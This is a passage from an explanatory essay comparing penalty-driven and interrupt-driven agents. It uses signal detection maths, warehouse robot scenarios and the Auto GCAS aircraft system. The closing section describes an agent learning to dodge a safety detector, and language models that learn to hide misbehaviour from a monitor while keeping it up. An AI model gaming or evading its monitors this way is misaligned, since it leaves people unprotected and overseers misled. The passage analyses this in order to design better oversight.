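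Halting the model doesn't reverse what it has already done. If the warehouse agent has sent a hundred wrong orders, the suppliers still have them, and a program it started on another computer may keep running. The guidance therefore makes whoever controls the agent's working environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects where necessary. They need a record of what the agent changed and, ideally, a way to undo several changes together.

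## Which agent is easier to predict?

A manager who wants a predictable robot may want to know when it will stop, what it will do next, or how it will behave in places where nobody has tested it. A robot can be predictable in one of these ways but not in another. For example, the braking robot always locks its wheels when its detector fires, but the manager may not know how often a coat on a hook will set off the detector.

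### When will an alarm go off?

*Signal detection theory* is the mathematics of deciding whether an unreliable reading means that something is there. Suppose the braking robot's detector gives a higher reading the more the scene ahead looks like a person. People usually produce high readings and empty aisles low ones, but a person in dark clothes may produce the same reading as a stack of boxes. The designers choose a threshold, and the wheels lock whenever the reading exceeds it. Lowering the threshold makes the robot stop for more people, but also for more boxes.

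The *hit rate* is the share of hazards that set off the alarm, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of safe steps that do. Suppose the hit rate is 99%, the false-alarm rate is 1%, and a person is in the way on one step in 10,000. Over 10,000 steps, the alarm will almost certainly catch the one hazard, but it will also go off on 1% of the 9,999 safe steps, or about 100 times. When the wheels lock, the chance that a person is there is therefore only about 1%. The *base rate*, the share of steps with a hazard, is so low that most alarms are false even when the false-alarm rate is small.

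The alarm may still be worth having. Let M be the loss from a missed hazard, F the loss from a false alarm, and p the probability of a hazard given the current reading. The robot should stop if

pM > (1 − p)F

If the penalty for a missed harm (M) is 1,000 points and the penalty for a false stop (F) is 1, the robot should stop whenever the probability of harm (p) is above about 0.1%. When a harm is rare and serious, most of a good alarm's stops will therefore be false alarms.

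The base rate matters because the same reading is weaker evidence of a person in an aisle where people seldom walk. The best threshold is the reading that is

(safe steps per hazard) × F/M

times as likely with a hazard as without one. In the quiet aisle, this is 9,999 × 1/1,000, or about 10. In a busy aisle with a person in the way on one step in 100, it is 99 × 1/1,000, or about 0.1. In the busy aisle, the robot should stop even for some readings that are several times more typical of a clear path.

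The table compares three thresholds for the same detector, assuming its readings follow bell curves of equal width with and without a hazard. The last two columns give the average points lost over 10,000 steps.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Loss in the quiet aisle | Loss in the busy aisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 5.9% | 591 | 684 |
| 99% | 1% | 110 | 1,099 |
| 95% | 0.13% | 63 | 5,013 |

The best of the three settings in the quiet aisle is the worst in the busy one, and vice versa.

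*Emotions and desires as interrupts* makes the same point with a burglar alarm. If the designer rewards the alarm only for detecting burglars, its best setting is to go off at the slightest hint of one, so it keeps waking the household. If the designer adds a very large reward for avoiding false alarms, its best setting is never to go off. The right compromise depends on who lives in the house and may change over time. The chapter argues that human fear has a similar problem. People tend to fear snakes and spiders more than cars, although cars are much more dangerous in a modern city, perhaps because these fears evolved in a different environment.

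An alarm's errors are partly predictable. As long as the surroundings stay the same, the manager can expect about 100 false alarms in every 10,000 steps, but can't predict which steps will cause them. If the robot moves from the night shift to the day shift, the threshold may be wrong.

### What can go wrong after the alarm?

An alarm can detect a real danger and still make things worse. If a robot needs four seconds to back away from a person, but the detector fires every two seconds and restarts the routine each time, the robot never gets away. Simon described such repeated interruptions in people, and noted that experimenters produced neurosis by making too many urgent demands on their subjects. Designers can have the robot ignore repeats of an alarm until it finishes responding, but it must still react to a new danger, such as a forklift coming up behind it.

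Halting is a poor response when standing still is dangerous. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so an emergency system has to keep flying it. One such system, Garmin Autoland, also lands it. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the system's only recorded activation in a real emergency was successful. One success is weak evidence of how often the system would fail, so confidence in it has to come mainly from testing. A system that has to reach a runway can also fail in many more ways than a brake can.

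False alarms also affect the people who work with the robot. A manager who has walked over to a hundred stopped robots and found a person in front of only one will probably stop checking, or may switch the detector off. A detector that catches 99% of hazards while it is on, but is on only half the time, catches just under 50% overall, far fewer than one that catches 90% and stays on.

### An alarm that takes over an aircraft

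The designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) had to deal with all these problems. The system takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground. Pilots sometimes fly working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented. Others do so because a tight turn has drained the blood from their brains and they have passed out, so a warning can't help them.

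Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student pilot who passed out in a turn. His aircraft fell from over three miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor shouted at him to recover, then rolled upright and climbed. The instructor couldn't tell whether the software or the student had done this until they watched the recording.

Auto GCAS, a system that keeps fighter jets from hitting the ground, continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot. It can use the same manoeuvre every time because fighters can climb steeply. According to the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, slower aircraft need at least three: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. Their pilots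 therefore can't be as sure as fighter pilots which way the aircraft will go.

The system has three requirements, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere with the pilot's flying.
3. Avoid collisions.

Avoiding collisions is the last of the collision avoidance system's three requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. *FAA VAIL Project* explains that a system with faulty information about the aircraft's orientation might pull it into the ground, so it switches itself off if it can't verify that information. Not interfering ranks above avoiding collisions because pilots turn off systems that keep interfering. Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, also rank preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

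*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes the tests used to set the threshold for an automatic recovery. Test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They also rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. These tests produced a *nuisance budget*, which is the time between the point when pilots would no longer consider an automatic recovery a nuisance and the last moment when the aircraft can still clear the ground. If pilots stop objecting four seconds before impact and the aircraft needs two and a half seconds to pull up (these numbers are invented), the budget is one and a half seconds.

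Earlier systems measured nuisance by height above the ground. The time left to avoid a crash is a better measure, because an aircraft flying level at 300 metres may be safe while one diving at the same height is about to crash. Waiting until the last moment also reduces false alarms, since a pilot rarely means to be that close to an unavoidable crash. The same method would work less well for the braking robot if a person could step out at any moment.

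Pilots can see when the system is about to act because two arrowheads on the display move towards each other as the danger grows, and the system takes over when they meet. The test pilots told Lyons and colleagues that the arrowheads helped them anticipate the system, and that they trusted it more because the manoeuvre resembled what they would have done. The most important influence on their trust was how well the system avoided false alarms.

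Ordinary pilots took longer to trust the system. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises surveys and interviews with F-16 pilots over three years. In the first year, their trust was moderate at best, and some units flew with the system off. By the third year, trust was very high, partly because of a video of the system saving a student. Over the same period, the activation rate in the study rose from about 10% to 34%, so more pilots had seen the system act. How well pilots could predict the system therefore depended on their experience as well as its design.

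Its record is good but hard to measure exactly. In tests that ended in 2010, it pulled the aircraft up 1,670 times without a failure, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.2% in similar conditions. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that it has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since 2014. The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025) gives a 2022 count of 12 F-16s and three F-22s saved.

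The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, accepts only one of those three F-22 cases as a save. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* explains that in one of the disputed cases the system only sounded a warning and the pilot recovered unaided. The Air Force counted this as a save because the pilot had been disoriented and, without the warning, would probably have flown too low or hit the water. Any count of saves depends on judging what would have happened otherwise.

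FAA VAIL Project also says that no F-16 has flown into the ground this way since the system was installed. But the U.S. Air Force (2021) classified the December 2020 loss of an F-16 in Michigan as this kind of accident. According to Popular Science, only about two-thirds of F-16s had Auto GCAS, so the claim may be true only of those.

The Michigan pilot was flying at night without satellite positioning and had been restarting the system that determines the aircraft's orientation. If Auto GCAS lacked reliable orientation data, it would have to switch itself off, so the fault that leaves a pilot disoriented can also disable the alarm.

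A similar system for older F/A-18s takes over only when the pilot has missed every warning. The Aviationist reports that the system's developers used 16 of their 64 test flights to look for false alarms over desert and mountains. The system behaved in flight as it had in the simulator, with only minor anomalies during the last flights. This is good evidence that engineers can predict how such a system will behave, at least in the kinds of flying they tested.

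### When a small change reverses the plan

To predict what the points robot will do, the manager has to know how it values each option. Suppose its short route is worth 45 points before any penalty and has an estimated 0.4% chance of a collision. A collision penalty of 1,000 points lowers the route's expected score to 45 − 4 = 41. A longer route with no people on it is worth 40.5.

| What changes | Short route | Long route | Choice |
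|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41 | 40.5 | Short |
| The estimated risk rises to 0.5% | 40 | 40.5 | Long |
| The penalty rises to 1,200 | 40.2 | 40.5 | Long |
| The estimated risk rises to 0.5%, and the short route earns one more point | 41 | 40.5 | Short |

Each of these changes alters the value of the short route by at most one point, but some make the robot change its route on every trip. The short route gains 4.5 points, so by the break-even rule the robot switches when its risk estimate passes 0.45%.

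If the true risk of hitting someone is 0.4% per trip, a robot that learns only from its own trips would need about 61,000 of them to have a 95% chance of estimating that risk to within 0.05 percentage points. By then it would have hit more than 200 people. Before that, two identical robots could easily settle on different routes because one happened to have an early accident.

The recent experiments on penalties had mixed results. Spoor and colleagues' repeated runs often differed widely, while some of the methods that Tomilin and colleagues tested stayed close to their safety limit under most settings. But an agent can stay within a limit on average while choosing different routes, so the second result is only weak evidence that a manager could predict what such an agent would do.

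A penalised agent is easiest to predict when one option is far better than the rest. If a detour is worth 20 points and driving into a person is worth −91, no plausible error in the estimates will change the choice. Designers could therefore measure the gap between the best option and the next best, and test most carefully where that gap is small.

A robot with an alarm can also change its response abruptly, since it stops for a reading just above the threshold and not for one just below it. But a fixed threshold doesn't depend on what the deliveries are worth, so the manager needs to know less about the robot to predict when the alarm will stop it.

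### Places where nobody has tested the robot

A reward can contain an error for years without any visible effect. Suppose the designers penalise collisions but not near misses, and they train the robot in a warehouse with a rough floor, where it has to drive slowly and so passes people at a safe speed. The company then moves it to a warehouse with a smooth floor, where it can drive much faster. It now passes people at full speed with a centimetre to spare, because this saves time and the reward doesn't penalise it. Tests in the first warehouse couldn't have revealed the error, because the robot couldn't drive that fast there.

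Errors in what the robot learns can stay hidden in the same way. If everyone in the first warehouse wears an orange vest, the robot may learn to avoid orange vests rather than people. It loses no points for this there, but it may drive straight at the first visitor who isn't wearing a vest.

A detector trained on images from the same warehouse could make the same mistake, so an interrupt isn't automatically more predictable in a new place. Auto GCAS is relatively predictable there because it calculates when to act from the aircraft's motion and a map. If the map is correct, engineers can work out how the system will respond to a mountain that no test pilot has flown near, but it presumably won't react to a new mast that is missing from the map. A shield has a similar limit because its guarantee depends on its model of the surroundings.

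An interrupt has a clearer advantage when its response routine is simple. If a child on a scooter enters the aisle, the braking robot will either lock its wheels or carry on with its plan, and the manager can prepare for both. The points robot might brake, swerve, reverse or speed up to get past. But the routine makes the braking robot predictable only while the routine is running. The rest of the time its planner chooses the route, and that planner may be as hard to predict as the points robot. Similarly, knowing how Auto GCAS responds doesn't help anyone predict where the pilot will fly next.

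### Penalising the agent for setting off the alarm

Designers may want to deduct points each time the alarm goes off, so that the robot learns to keep away from people. The robot can avoid the penalty by passing close to fewer people, or by passing close to them in ways the detector misses.

Suppose the robot passes closely in front of people 100 times a week, and the detector catches 99 of these passes. The robot loses ten points for each alarm, or 990 points a week. It then finds that the detector catches only 20% of passes made from behind a shelf. If it makes all 100 passes there, it loses 200 points. If it keeps away from people, it loses no points to alarms but 400 to longer routes. The robot therefore loses the fewest points by passing people from behind the shelf.

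Alarms fall from 99 to 20 a week, so the manager may conclude that the robot has become safer, although people are in as much danger as before. The detector's tested hit rate of 99% no longer applies, because the robot has changed which situations the detector faces. The robot can learn to do this by trial and error, without understanding the detector, just as the agent in Road Runner learned to get past its blocker. Language models trained with penalties from a monitor can also learn to keep misbehaving while hiding the signs.

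People may also adapt to an alarm. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could use the arrowheads to judge how close they can safely get to the ground, and could fly more aggressively because they expect Auto GCAS to save them. The system's design assumes that pilots fly as they did before they had it.

This is less of a problem if the penalty comes from a separate measure of harm, such as reports of near misses, while the alarm only stops the robot. The robot may still learn to avoid the halts if they slow it down, so its training also has to prevent that. Designers can keep a second detector that has no effect on the reward and compare its count with the first detector's. If the first count falls and the second doesn't, the robot has probably found a blind spot in the first detector. But if the designers keep retraining the robot until the second detector finds nothing, they may select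 a robot that gets past both.
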